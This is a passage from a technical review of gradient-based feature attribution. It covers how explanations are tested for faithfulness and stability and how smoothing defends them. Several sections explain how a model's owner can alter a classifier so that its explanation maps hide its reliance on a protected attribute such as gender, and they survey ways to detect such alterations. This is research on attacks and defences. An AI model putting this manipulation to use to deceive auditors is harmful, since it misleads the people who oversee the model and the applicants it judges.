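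They conclude that an altered model can match any target map with a mean squared error of at most d/D, after scaling all slopes and target scores to lie between −½ and ½. The proof treats the first d features as the directions along the manifold, and the bound can fail when those directions mix many pixels. For example, suppose the data are uniformly grey 784-pixel pictures, so d is 1. If the original model has a slope of ½ for every pixel, any model that agrees with it on the data has slopes that add up to 392. If the target is −½ for every pixel, its scores add up to −392, so the mean squared error is at least 1, whereas the bound would be 1/784. The theorem about normal slopes still holds, and a target unrelated to the data would usually lie mostly across a low-dimensional manifold anyway.

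### Altered image classifiers

For neural networks, Anders and colleagues trained the altered model instead of constructing it. They adjusted the original network's weights to reduce a loss with one term for the explanation and one for the outputs, the same kind of loss that Dombrowski and colleagues used to alter images. The target map was a picture of the number 42. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and VGG16 for CIFAR-10.

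On test images, the altered networks' maps closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. One altered network could produce misleading maps for the gradient, gradient × input and IG at the same time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Explanation attacked | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
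| Gradient | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
| Gradient × input | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| IG | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| LRP | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. That fits the first two datasets, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, so the predictions there were only approximately preserved.

Their work built on *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019), which fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers with a similar penalty. For some of the altered networks, the explanations highlighted the frame of every picture, regardless of its content. Others swapped the explanations for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in pictures containing both. The swap worked well on VGG19 but almost never on DenseNet121. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

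Heo and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had changed which pixels a network relied on. When they deleted pixels in the order ranked by the original map, the original and altered versions of DenseNet121 responded almost identically. Deleting pixels in the order ranked by the altered map had less effect than deleting them at random. This suggests that the network still used much the same pixels and that its new map misidentified them.

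### Projecting explanations onto the data manifold

Two models that agree on the manifold also have the same slopes along it. Anders and colleagues therefore propose keeping only the tangent part of the gradient. In the loan example, this gives (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for both models, and gender dominates again. For IG, they project each gradient along the path onto the tangent directions at the input, because points on the path may not lie on the manifold.

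The projected maps of the original and altered image classifiers looked similar, which suggests that the manipulation had mostly used normal directions. Anders and colleagues also trained networks to manipulate the projected maps directly, but this worked much less well, even when they more than doubled the weight of the explanation term in the loss.

The defence depends on knowing the tangent directions, which they had to estimate from data. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they fitted a 30-dimensional plane to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed for CIFAR-10 because an image's nearest neighbours were not slight variations of it. Instead, they trained one autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) per class and used the directions in which its reconstructions varied most as the tangent directions. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and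 they describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

In the loan example, the added slopes are so large that an error of just 0.05 degrees in the tilt of the estimated plane would let through a term as big as the weight on gender. But the bank also needs the data to fit the plane very closely. If an applicant's taxes differed from 0.4 times income by just 0.001, the added term would change the logit by 1. The defence is probably weakest where the manifold curves sharply and the data are sparse, since neighbouring points there give a poor estimate of the tangent directions.

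Projection also removes information that some users need. If the bank later lends to people who pay a different tax rate, the altered model will give them extreme scores. Users could have foreseen this from the ordinary gradient but not from the projected one.

### Adding one function to every logit

Classifiers offer another way to change explanations, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, set out. The softmax turns the logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities

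pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C)).

Adding the same function q(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(q(x)). This factor cancels, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. Each logit's gradient changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇q, and the model's owner can choose q freely. If q is linear, it adds no curvature to the logits.

This leaves the probabilities unchanged for every possible input, not just for real data, so no test of the probabilities can detect it. Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold doesn't remove q's effect, because q can vary along the manifold.

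Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, changed the explanations of a VGG19 network by altering the model without retraining it. They summed the activations in the top-left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the channels of a late layer. In their examples, the highlighted area in heatmaps computed from the logits moved to the top-left corner for both "soccer ball" and "maze". Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

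Explaining a probability therefore solves this problem, but it has drawbacks. The gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret point out that noise can then dominate the gradient of the loss. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that gradient and integration methods located the relevant part of an image better when they explained logits. One way to avoid the shrinking gradient is to explain the log-odds, log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). The log-odds depend only on the probabilities, so q still cancels. Their gradient is the probability's gradient divided by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which removes the factor that causes the shrinking.

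### Detecting altered models

Heo and colleagues added random noise to the weights to test whether the manipulation was fragile. The original and altered networks lost accuracy at similar rates, and the altered explanations mostly persisted. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Making it produce a convincing false map lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes) by about 10 percentage points.

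*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations against real data. Its method, AXE, tries to predict the model's output from only the features the explanation ranks highest, using the nearest neighbours in the dataset. AXE never queries the model at artificial inputs, so off-manifold changes to the model can't affect the test.

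The test of AXE covered ten combinations of dataset and altered model, in lending and criminal justice. Each model used race or gender, but its off-manifold response was designed to fool LIME or SHAP, which explain a model by querying it at altered inputs. AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones in all ten cases. Two other tests, which perturb features and measure the change in output, got half of their comparisons wrong.

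Rawal and colleagues did not test gradient maps, and they wrote the competing explanations by hand, each with one important feature. AXE should detect the misleading explanation in the loan example, because income and taxes predict the decisions poorly without gender. But it couldn't distinguish gender from an exact duplicate of it, since both predict the output equally well.

Sarpong and Commey recommend restricting queries to the data manifold to counter models that fool LIME and SHAP. This restriction isn't enough for gradient methods. In the loan example, the whole integration path lies in the data plane, but the gradient at each point still includes the model's slope in directions that leave the plane.

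*ExpProof* (2025) uses cryptography to let a company prove, without revealing its model, that it computed an explanation correctly. It can't rule out that the company trained the model to give innocuous explanations. Ruling that out would also require a proof of the training process. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that detection strategies exist but that, in general, none can eliminate such manipulation completely.

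### When altering a model requires curvature

Attacks that change the input depend on curvature because they exploit the difference between one model's gradients at two points. Altering the model changes the gradient at the same point, and low curvature in both the original and altered models doesn't limit how much it can change. For example, the altered loan model's gradient map is perfectly stable but still hides the role of gender.

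If the data manifold is curved, the altered model's output may have to curve too, but not necessarily by much. Suppose every input has length 1, so the data lie on a sphere. Adding k(‖x‖² − 1)/2 to the output leaves its values on the data unchanged but adds an outward gradient of size k there. As k grows, the normalized curvature on the sphere approaches 1, the curvature of the sphere itself.

Changing an explanation by altering the model requires high curvature only if the explained output must stay almost the same everywhere, including away from the data. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding ε sin(mx), which never changes the output by more than ε but can change its slope by up to mε. The second derivative of the added term reaches m²ε.

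Some such bending is unavoidable if the two models' outputs must stay close everywhere. Suppose the outputs never differ by more than ε, but their slopes in some direction differ by s at one point. Let M be the largest second derivative, in absolute value, of the difference between the models in that direction. Between a distance t before the point and a distance t after it, the difference must change by at least 2st − Mt². At t = s/M this is s²/M, which can't exceed 2ε, so M is at least s²/(2ε). For example, changing a slope by 1 while keeping the outputs within 0.001 of each other requires the difference to have a second derivative of at least 500 somewhere. The owner of the loan model doesn't face this requirement because the two models have to agree only on real applicants.

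## How faithfulness and stability are tested

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained network, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Most faithfulness tests change the input, usually by removing features, and compare the change in output with the change predicted from the attributions. Stability tests compare the explanations of similar inputs. Curvature affects both kinds of test. An attribution gives each feature one number, and if the output is curved, those numbers may not predict the effect of every removal.

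### Removal when features interact

To remove a feature, researchers set it to a replacement value, such as black for a pixel. The functions x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ both equal 1 at the input (1, 1). If 0 is both the baseline and the replacement value, removing either feature lowers the first function to 0, while the second stays at 1 unless both features are removed.

| | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
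| Drop in output on removing either feature alone | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output on removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| IG | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

IG gives each feature a score of ½ in both functions, although the functions respond to removal in opposite ways. This score is the average of a feature's effect when it is removed first and its effect when it is removed last. The gradient exactly predicts the effect of removing either feature alone, because each function is linear in each feature separately. But for removing both features, it predicts a drop of 2 for one function and 0 for the other, when the true drop is 1 for both.

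If the features don't interact, IG scores match the effect of every removal, as noted earlier. Exact IG then gets the best possible result on any removal test that replaces features with IG's baseline values and doesn't retrain the model. If it does badly on such a test, the features must interact.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes features one after another, starting with the highest score. Let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the input after k removals and n the number of features. The deletion score is the area under a plot of the output against the fraction removed:

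(1/n) × [½f(x⁽⁰⁾) + f(x⁽¹⁾) + … + f(x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾) + ½f(x⁽ⁿ⁾)].

A low area is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts from an input with all features removed, or from a blurred image, and restores features in the same order. A high area is good in this test.

Both tests use only the order of the scores, and when inputs interact, the order that does best on one test can differ from the order that does best on the other. For example, IG gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 for f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.4x₃ at (1, 1, 1), again with 0 as the baseline.

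| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (the IG order) | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Either x₁ or x₂ is enough to keep the output high, so in the deletion test the output falls early only if we remove both early. In the insertion test, restoring the second of them adds nothing, so we should restore it last. No order is best on both tests, even though we know the function completely.

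Another weakness is that a search algorithm can look for the order that changes the prediction most. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that such a search gives excellent test results but no longer serves to describe the model.

### Correlation over random subsets

MuFidelity uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It draws many random subsets S of k features and calculates

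the correlation, over S, between Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ and f(x) − f(x with S removed),

where φᵢ is the score of feature i. A correlation of 1 means that subsets with a higher total score cause proportionately larger drops. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, credit this form of test to Ancona and colleagues, who set the removed features to zero.

For the same model and explanation, the correlation can change from −1 to +1 depending on k, the number of features removed at a time. In the three-feature function above, removing one feature at a time gives drops of 0, 0 and 0.4. The IG scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the correlation is −1. Removing two at a time gives a drop of 1 for x₁ and x₂ together and 0.4 for either other pair. The summed scores are 1, 0.9 and 0.9, so the correlation is +1.

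Multiplying every score by ten also leaves the correlation unchanged. So does adding 100 to every score, because the total for each subset of size k then rises by the same amount, 100 × k. A method can therefore get a perfect correlation even if its scores add up to a total far from the change in output.

For images, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches. They object to removing scattered pixels because the surrounding pixels still contain most of the information.

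### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues replace the correlation with a squared error, which does take account of scale. They draw a random perturbation I, subtract it from the input, and define infidelity as

the average over I of [I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

In this formula φ is a list of slopes, so an IG score has to be divided by dᵢ before it goes in.

For the gradient, curvature determines the error directly. By the earlier Taylor expansion, with I in place of d, the gradient's prediction is off by about ½IᵀHI. If I is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature, averaging the square gives

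infidelity ≈ (σ⁴/4) × [(tr H)² + 2‖H‖²],

where tr H is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries and ‖H‖ is here its Frobenius norm. Doubling the noise makes the infidelity 16 times larger. A gradient map can thus get a bad result in a strongly curved model even though every slope in it is correct. The approximation holds only for small perturbations of a smooth model. In a ReLU network, the gradient's error is exactly zero until a perturbation crosses a kink.

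For larger perturbations, the best explanation depends on which features change together. The table gives the slopes that minimize infidelity for the first two functions.

| Perturbations | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove x₁ or remove x₂ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Remove x₁, remove x₂ or remove both, equally often | ⅔, ⅔ | ⅓, ⅓ |
| Always remove both | any two numbers that add up to 1 | any two numbers that add up to 1 |

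With single removals only, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and integrated gradients has 1/4. With the equal mixture, the gradient has 1/3 and integrated gradients has 1/6, so their ranking reverses. Even the best possible slopes leave an infidelity of 1/9 in the mixture.

### The explanation with the lowest infidelity

Yeh and colleagues derive a general formula for the best explanation. Write IG(I) for the average gradient on the straight line from x − I to x, and E for an average over perturbations. The minimum is at

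φ* = (E[IIᵀ])⁻¹ E[IIᵀ IG(I)].

By completeness, I·IG(I) equals f(x) − f(x − I), so the formula simplifies to

φ* = (E[IIᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))].

This is ordinary least-squares regression of the drop in output on the perturbation. Yeh and colleagues interpret it as a smoothed version of IG, with the matrix IIᵀ replacing the usual weights of a moving average. For Gaussian noise with the same variance in every feature, φ* equals the average of ∇f(x − I), by integration by parts, and this average is SmoothGrad.

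The formula assumes that E[IIᵀ] has an inverse, which requires the perturbations to vary in every direction. A single fixed perturbation fails this condition. So does a set of patches in which two pixels always disappear together, because the test then determines only the sum of the two pixels' effects. To get an answer in such cases, Yeh and colleagues suggest using a pseudo-inverse or adding a small diagonal matrix. For the last row of the table, the pseudo-inverse gives ½ and ½, but the equal split comes from the calculation and is not evidence about the model.

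The choice of perturbations largely decides which explanation method has the lowest infidelity. Tiny changes to one feature at a time favour the gradient, and a particular weighting of feature subsets favours the Shapley value. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal explanations have the lowest infidelity because they explicitly minimize it. Infidelity is most informative when the perturbations match the changes a user wants to predict.

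### Maximum sensitivity

For stability, Yeh and colleagues measure the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input:

SENS_MAX = max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖.

For the gradient map of a smooth model, the sensitivity is at most r times the largest ‖H‖ in that neighbourhood, where ‖H‖ now means the spectral norm. For small r, it is about r‖H(x)‖. Dividing by the length of the original map to remove the effect of scale gives approximately r times the normalized curvature. So for gradient maps, low sensitivity mainly indicates that the model has little curvature around x.

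Researchers usually estimate the maximum sensitivity from random samples, which can badly underestimate it. Suppose the gradient of the digit classifier changes quickly in only one of the 784 directions. A random step of length r typically moves only r/28 in that direction, and the best of ten random steps moves about r/15. An attacker would move the full distance r in that direction. A low sampled sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that a map will withstand an attack.

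Full stability isn't always desirable either. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that, in general, no single attribution method can be both robust and recourse-sensitive, meaning that its scores point users towards a change that would get them a better decision. For example, suppose a model uses one feature and accepts applicants whose value is at least 1 or at most −1, and applicants can change their value by at most 1. An applicant at 0.1 must increase it to be accepted, and one at −0.1 must decrease it. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere between them, where it gives no direction, even though every applicant in that range could be accepted.

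Stability and faithfulness can still improve together. Yeh and colleagues show that an explanation that varies much more than the model must have high infidelity at some nearby point. They also prove that averaging explanations over a neighbourhood gives an explanation whose infidelity is at most C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity there. C₁ is small if the model's response varies little across the neighbourhood compared with the explanations' errors, and C₂ is small if those errors cancel. The printed theorem is stated for C₁ up to 0.71, but the bound makes sense only below 0.25, because the denominator is negative above that.

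An explanation method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. On MNIST, the explanation designed for square patches had the lowest infidelity and the lowest sensitivity of the methods compared. On ImageNet, it again had the lowest infidelity but had the highest sensitivity.

### Unrealistic inputs and replacement values

Removing features often creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. The output may then fall because the input is strange, not because it lacks evidence for the class. Cai and colleagues describe this as a major concern with all tests that alter the input without changing the model.

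For example, the altered loan model from the previous section has a linear logit, so its IG scores perfectly pass any removal test that uses the same baseline, even though they hide the role of gender. The test supports this misleading explanation because it evaluates the model on applicants who can't exist.

The replacement value also affects the result. If removed pixels are replaced with black, removing a pixel that is already black changes nothing, even if it belongs to the object. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* notes that networks trained on blurred or slightly noisy images can be at least as confident about such images as about the originals. For these networks, blurring a region may not remove the evidence in it. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, also object that removal scores depend on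 the baseline and the order of removal. They add that two maps can differ in fine detail even when the correlation between scores and drops is high.

Cai and colleagues recommend removing features with the same baseline that the explanation used, since the baseline defines what it means for a feature to be absent. This makes the comparison consistent, but it also hides any problem with the baseline. For instance, a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, and a test that blackens pixels will always confirm that score because it leaves those pixels unchanged. Repeating the test with a second replacement value would show how much the result depends on the value chosen.

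### Removal with retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to deal with unrealistic inputs. They remove the highest-scoring k% of pixels from every image in the dataset, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy, A(k). They do the same with randomly chosen pixels, which gives A_random(k). The result for an explanation is

A_random(k) − A(k),

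and a large positive number is good. The altered images are no longer unfamiliar, because the new network trained on them. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than random removal.

The explanations may still be correct, because ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which may differ from what the original network used. If two features are exact duplicates and the network uses only one, a correct explanation marks that one, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns from the other. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the label. If an explanation marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten 3 and ROAR replaces them with mid-grey, the new network is trained on an image of a grey 3.

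Cai and colleagues identify another cause, which they call the sign issue. When features are removed from the highest score down, those with negative scores are removed last, and these can be highly informative. A feature can support the correct class and still get a negative score when the explained output is a softmax probability. For example, suppose a patch raises the logit for "kite" by 1 and the logit for "eagle" by 3. If these are the only classes and were equally likely without the patch, the patch lowers the probability of "kite" from 0.5 to 0.12. The patch then stays in the image while features with higher scores are removed, and the new network can use it to recognize kites.

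Their first remedy is to rank pixels by absolute score. The second is to keep the highest-scoring pixels and remove the rest, so that a good explanation leads to high accuracy after retraining. They also propose fine-tuning only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the training data. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and preserves more of the original model, since the earlier layers stay fixed.

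Cai and colleagues compared the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG on three image datasets with 90% of the pixels removed. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random, and IG ranged from best of the three on one dataset to worst on another. Under the tests that keep the highest-scoring pixels, IG came first every time. They treat this as support for the new tests because they expected IG to win on theoretical grounds. That reasoning is partly circular if the tests are meant to measure how good IG is, so the consistency across datasets is better evidence.

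Cai and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that IG was hardly better than random in the new tests on Swin-T, a vision transformer. They suggest saturation or interactions as the cause, and illustrate interactions with f = (x₁ − x₂)², baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). IG gives both features zero, yet removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. IG misses the interaction here because its straight path stays on the line x₁ = x₂, where both slopes are zero. Cai and colleagues say instead that opposing contributions cancel along the path, but contributions of 1 and −1 appear only on other paths, such as the one that moves x₁ first.

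Retraining would expose the altered loan model. Removing gender from the data makes the decisions much harder to predict, whereas removing income has no effect because taxes contain the same information. However, retraining measures how useful the data is, so it may miss a flaw in one particular model, such as the logit's extreme response to an unusual tax rate.

### Randomizing the model's weights

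Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test in 2018 that removes nothing. They replace some or all of the trained weights θ with random weights θ′ and compare the two explanations of the same image, for example by

the rank correlation between φ(f_θ, x) and φ(f_θ′, x).

One test changes a network's weights and measures the correlation between its explanation maps before and after. If the correlation stays high, the explanation apparently doesn't depend on what the network learned. A companion test trains a network on randomly reassigned labels and compares its maps with the original network's. Sarpong and Commey recount that the best-known result was that guided backpropagation failed the first test.

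Yeh and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on how the maps are processed. They randomized the last layer of a ResNet-50 and calculated the rank correlation with and without taking absolute values of the scores.

| Explanation | Signed scores | Absolute values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| IG | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Lowest infidelity for square patches | 0.13 | 0.28 |

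Every method passed when the scores kept their signs. A linear model shows why taking absolute values can matter so much. If we flip the signs of half its weights at random, the signed scores wᵢxᵢ become nearly uncorrelated with the old ones, but their absolute values stay the same. An explanation that discards signs would seem not to depend on the model, even though the signed scores changed as they should.

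A correct explanation can also fail a randomization test. Randomizing the last layer leaves the earlier layers able to detect edges, so the new network's output may depend on many of the same pixels, and a correct explanation of it would then resemble the old one. Pixels that match the baseline get an IG score of zero in both networks, which adds to the similarity. Sarpong and Commey call the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient. Passing isn't sufficient, since a map of random noise generated from the weights would pass, but "necessary" is too strong unless the two networks are known to rely on different features.

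### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can also build a task in which they know what the model relies on. Yeh and colleagues made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network on images whose captions always agreed with the picture, and it came to rely on the picture. For the second network, they replaced 60% of the pictures with ones from the wrong class, so it came to rely on the caption. They confirmed this by testing each network on each half separately. The second network, for instance, was 98% accurate from the caption and 50% from the picture.

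Sixteen people then used the explanations to judge which half a network relied on. Guessing would give 50%.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| IG | 0.35 | 53% |
| Lowest infidelity for removing either half | 0.00 | 88% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity agrees with human judgement in general. The two do rank the methods in the same order, but results for the first three methods were all close to guessing, and there were only 32 judgements per method. The fourth method also had a large advantage because they built it from the effects of removing the left or right half, which were the two possible answers. The experiment supports measuring the effect that a user wants to know about, but it is weaker evidence that infidelity with other perturbations would predict usefulness.

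Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text by Bastings and colleagues that inserts a known shortcut word into the training data, verifies that the model uses it, and checks whether the word ranks near the top of the explanation's scores. Sarpong and Commey distinguish such tests from comparisons with human annotations, such as a box drawn around the object. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation should give high scores outside the box.

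The correct attribution can be ambiguous even when the model is fully known. For example, we know everything about the function x₁x₂, but its output can be divided between the two features in more than one way. Artificial tasks therefore work best for questions that can be answered without dividing the output, such as whether the model ignores the caption.

### Disagreement among tests

Sarpong and Commey report a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with one another. A method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another, and some measures depended strongly on settings that the measures' inventors hadn't documented. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several tests and reporting where they disagree.

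Averaging the results into one score would hide why they disagree. With the three-feature function, MuFidelity gave −1 and +1 because removing one feature has a different effect from removing two, and the average of 0 describes neither effect. A user who worries about a single faulty sensor should test single removals, while someone who wants to know which part of an image is sufficient for a prediction should use insertion or keep-and-retrain.

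### A limit on complete and linear methods

An explanation can predict removals perfectly and still mislead a user about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), prove a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear, such as IG and SHAP. Linear here means that, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that the method would give to that feature's function alone. Together with completeness, this fixes feature i's score for such a model at fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ). (For methods that compare the input with many reference inputs, an average over those inputs replaces fᵢ(bᵢ).)

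The theorem also needs two conditions. The class of possible models must be rich enough that a function's behaviour near the input does little to restrict its behaviour further away, a condition neural networks easily meet. The baseline, or at least some of the reference inputs, must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

A score from a complete method doesn't always show whether a slight increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. For example, suppose two models each have one feature t, with baseline 0 and input 1. The first is f(t) = t. The second rises with slope 3 until t = ½ and then falls with slope −1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But increasing t to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.9.

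Any rule for interpreting the score must give the answer "raises" with the same probability p for both models. It is then right with probability p about the first and 1 − p about the second, so the two success rates add up to 1, as they would with random guessing. The general proof also uses the fact that, whatever the model does near the input, we can adjust it between there and the baseline to give the score any chosen value.

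If all the models in the class are possible, the theorem rules out reliable conclusions about local behaviour from the scores alone. The scores are still correct, since removing the feature does lower both outputs by 1. The success rates are for the worst case, so the theorem doesn't show that IG performs at chance on networks as people train them in practice. Sarpong and Commey misstate the theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from IG's scores, and IG satisfies both completeness and linearity.

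The plain gradient, which isn't complete, does distinguish the two models, with slopes of 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues also advise users to define their question concretely and answer it by evaluating the model repeatedly. In this example, one evaluation at t = 1.1 is enough.

### Replies to the theorem

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops the completeness axiom, which it calls overly restrictive, and keeps only linearity. It chooses attributions for functions that equal 1 in one region and 0 elsewhere, then adds up those attributions to explain a full model.

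*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, drops both axioms. It learns scores by training a mask that keeps k components, and the mask depends only on how the scores compare with one another. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the mask unchanged, so the scores' total has no meaning. The theorem doesn't apply to the method, but that isn't evidence that its scores predict local behaviour any better.

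Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the problem extends beyond complete and linear methods. They start with all functions in a class that match the model's prediction at x, then keep only those that also match its explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. For the class of all differentiable functions, even the exact gradient isn't informative. Intuitively, any function can bend sharply just beside x to get the required slope while staying the same almost everywhere else.

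This is compatible with the gradient's success in the example above, because Günther and colleagues' definition of information concerns the whole function, while the example concerned an arbitrarily small neighbourhood. Their conclusion that current local explanations are "meaningless" without further assurances about the model is therefore stronger than their definition supports. They also prove that the gradient becomes informative if the class contains only functions with small gradients and low curvature, and that explanations can become informative if the provider guarantees that they hold throughout a region around x.

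The theorem also constrains IG less when curvature is limited. By the earlier formula for IG's correction to a single gradient, IGᵢ/dᵢ differs from the slope at the input by at most half the largest |(Hd)ᵢ| on the path. If |IGᵢ/dᵢ| is larger than that, its sign correctly shows whether a slight increase in feature i would raise the output. In the example, dᵢ and the score are both 1, so any smooth model whose second derivative stays below 2 in absolute value must be rising at the input. This restriction doesn't apply to the second model, because its slope drops by 4 at the kink. Applying the bound to a real network requires a guaranteed limit on Hd along the whole path, and checking the curvature at a few sampled points can't provide one.

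## Smoothing the explanation and training less curved models

Sharp bends in a model's output make its explanations easy to change, so researchers have tried to remove the bends. Some compute the explanation from a smoother version of the trained model, and others train the model to bend less. Most of their experiments test the explanations' stability, and few test their faithfulness.

### Beta-smoothing and SmoothGrad

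Dombrowski and colleagues proposed beta-smoothing as a defence against their own attack. It replaces every ReLU in a trained network with softplus and computes the explanation on this altered copy, while the original network still makes the predictions. The softplus parameter β controls how gradually each unit switches on, and they found a value around 1 works well.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the ReLUs. It adds Gaussian noise to several copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Users typically use 10 to 50 copies, and each copy needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, while beta-smoothing needs only one forward and backward pass in total.

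For a network with a single unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same map. The gradient of f(x) = ReLU(w·x) is w if w·x is positive and zero if it is negative. Its average over noisy copies is therefore w times the probability that a noisy copy lands on the positive side. Suppose the component of the noise along w has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian. That probability is then

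1 / (1 + exp(−β(w·x)/‖w‖)),

which is exactly the slope of softplus with parameter β/‖w‖. For example, if β and ‖w‖ are both 1, moving from w·x = −0.5 to w·x = 0.5 raises the smoothed gradient from 0.38w to 0.62w. The plain gradient jumps from 0 to w.

SmoothGrad's noise is Gaussian, so the match is only approximate. The paper gives 1.74/β as the variance of the closest Gaussian, but this is its standard deviation. With that standard deviation, the probabilities from the two kinds of noise differ by at most about 0.014.

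The theorem doesn't extend to deeper networks. A softplus unit with parameter β corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 1.74/(β‖w‖), so if two units in a layer have weight vectors of length 1 and 10, no single noise level matches both. Softplus also raises each unit's output, by 0.69/β when its input is zero, and passes the raised values to later layers. Dombrowski and colleagues report that the two methods still give visually similar maps for deep networks.

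Too much smoothing makes the explanation useless. Because softplus_β(z) = softplus_1(βz)/β, the smoothed network's gradient at x equals the gradient at βx of the same network with β = 1 and all its biases multiplied by β. As β approaches zero, so does βx, and the maps for all images converge to the same map. That map is perfectly stable, so users can't rely on a stability test to detect when β is too low.

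### Attacks on smoothed explanations

Dombrowski and colleagues altered images to manipulate their ordinary explanation maps, then recomputed the maps of the altered images with progressively lower values of β. For all six explanation methods, the maps moved back towards the original explanations. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

In that test, the attacker didn't know about the smoothing. In a harder test, the researchers ran 100 targeted attacks directly on the smoothed explanations, with β set to 0.8. The smoothed maps were less similar to the attacker's target than unsmoothed maps were, although the attacks altered the images by at least as much. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing resisted the attacks about equally well.

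The attacks on the beta-smoothed gradient ran for 500 steps, compared with 1,500 for the plain gradient, and used a learning rate a quarter as high, which may have made them weaker. But the attacks on SmoothGrad ran for 1,500 steps at a higher learning rate than those on the plain gradient and still did worse, so the number of steps probably doesn't explain the whole result.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) explains why SmoothGrad is stable for networks of any depth. The average gradient over noisy copies of an input equals the gradient of the average output, so a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a surrogate model, the original blurred with Gaussian noise. If the original model's output f satisfies |f| ≤ F everywhere and the noise has standard deviation σ, the surrogate's gradient changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance between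 inputs.

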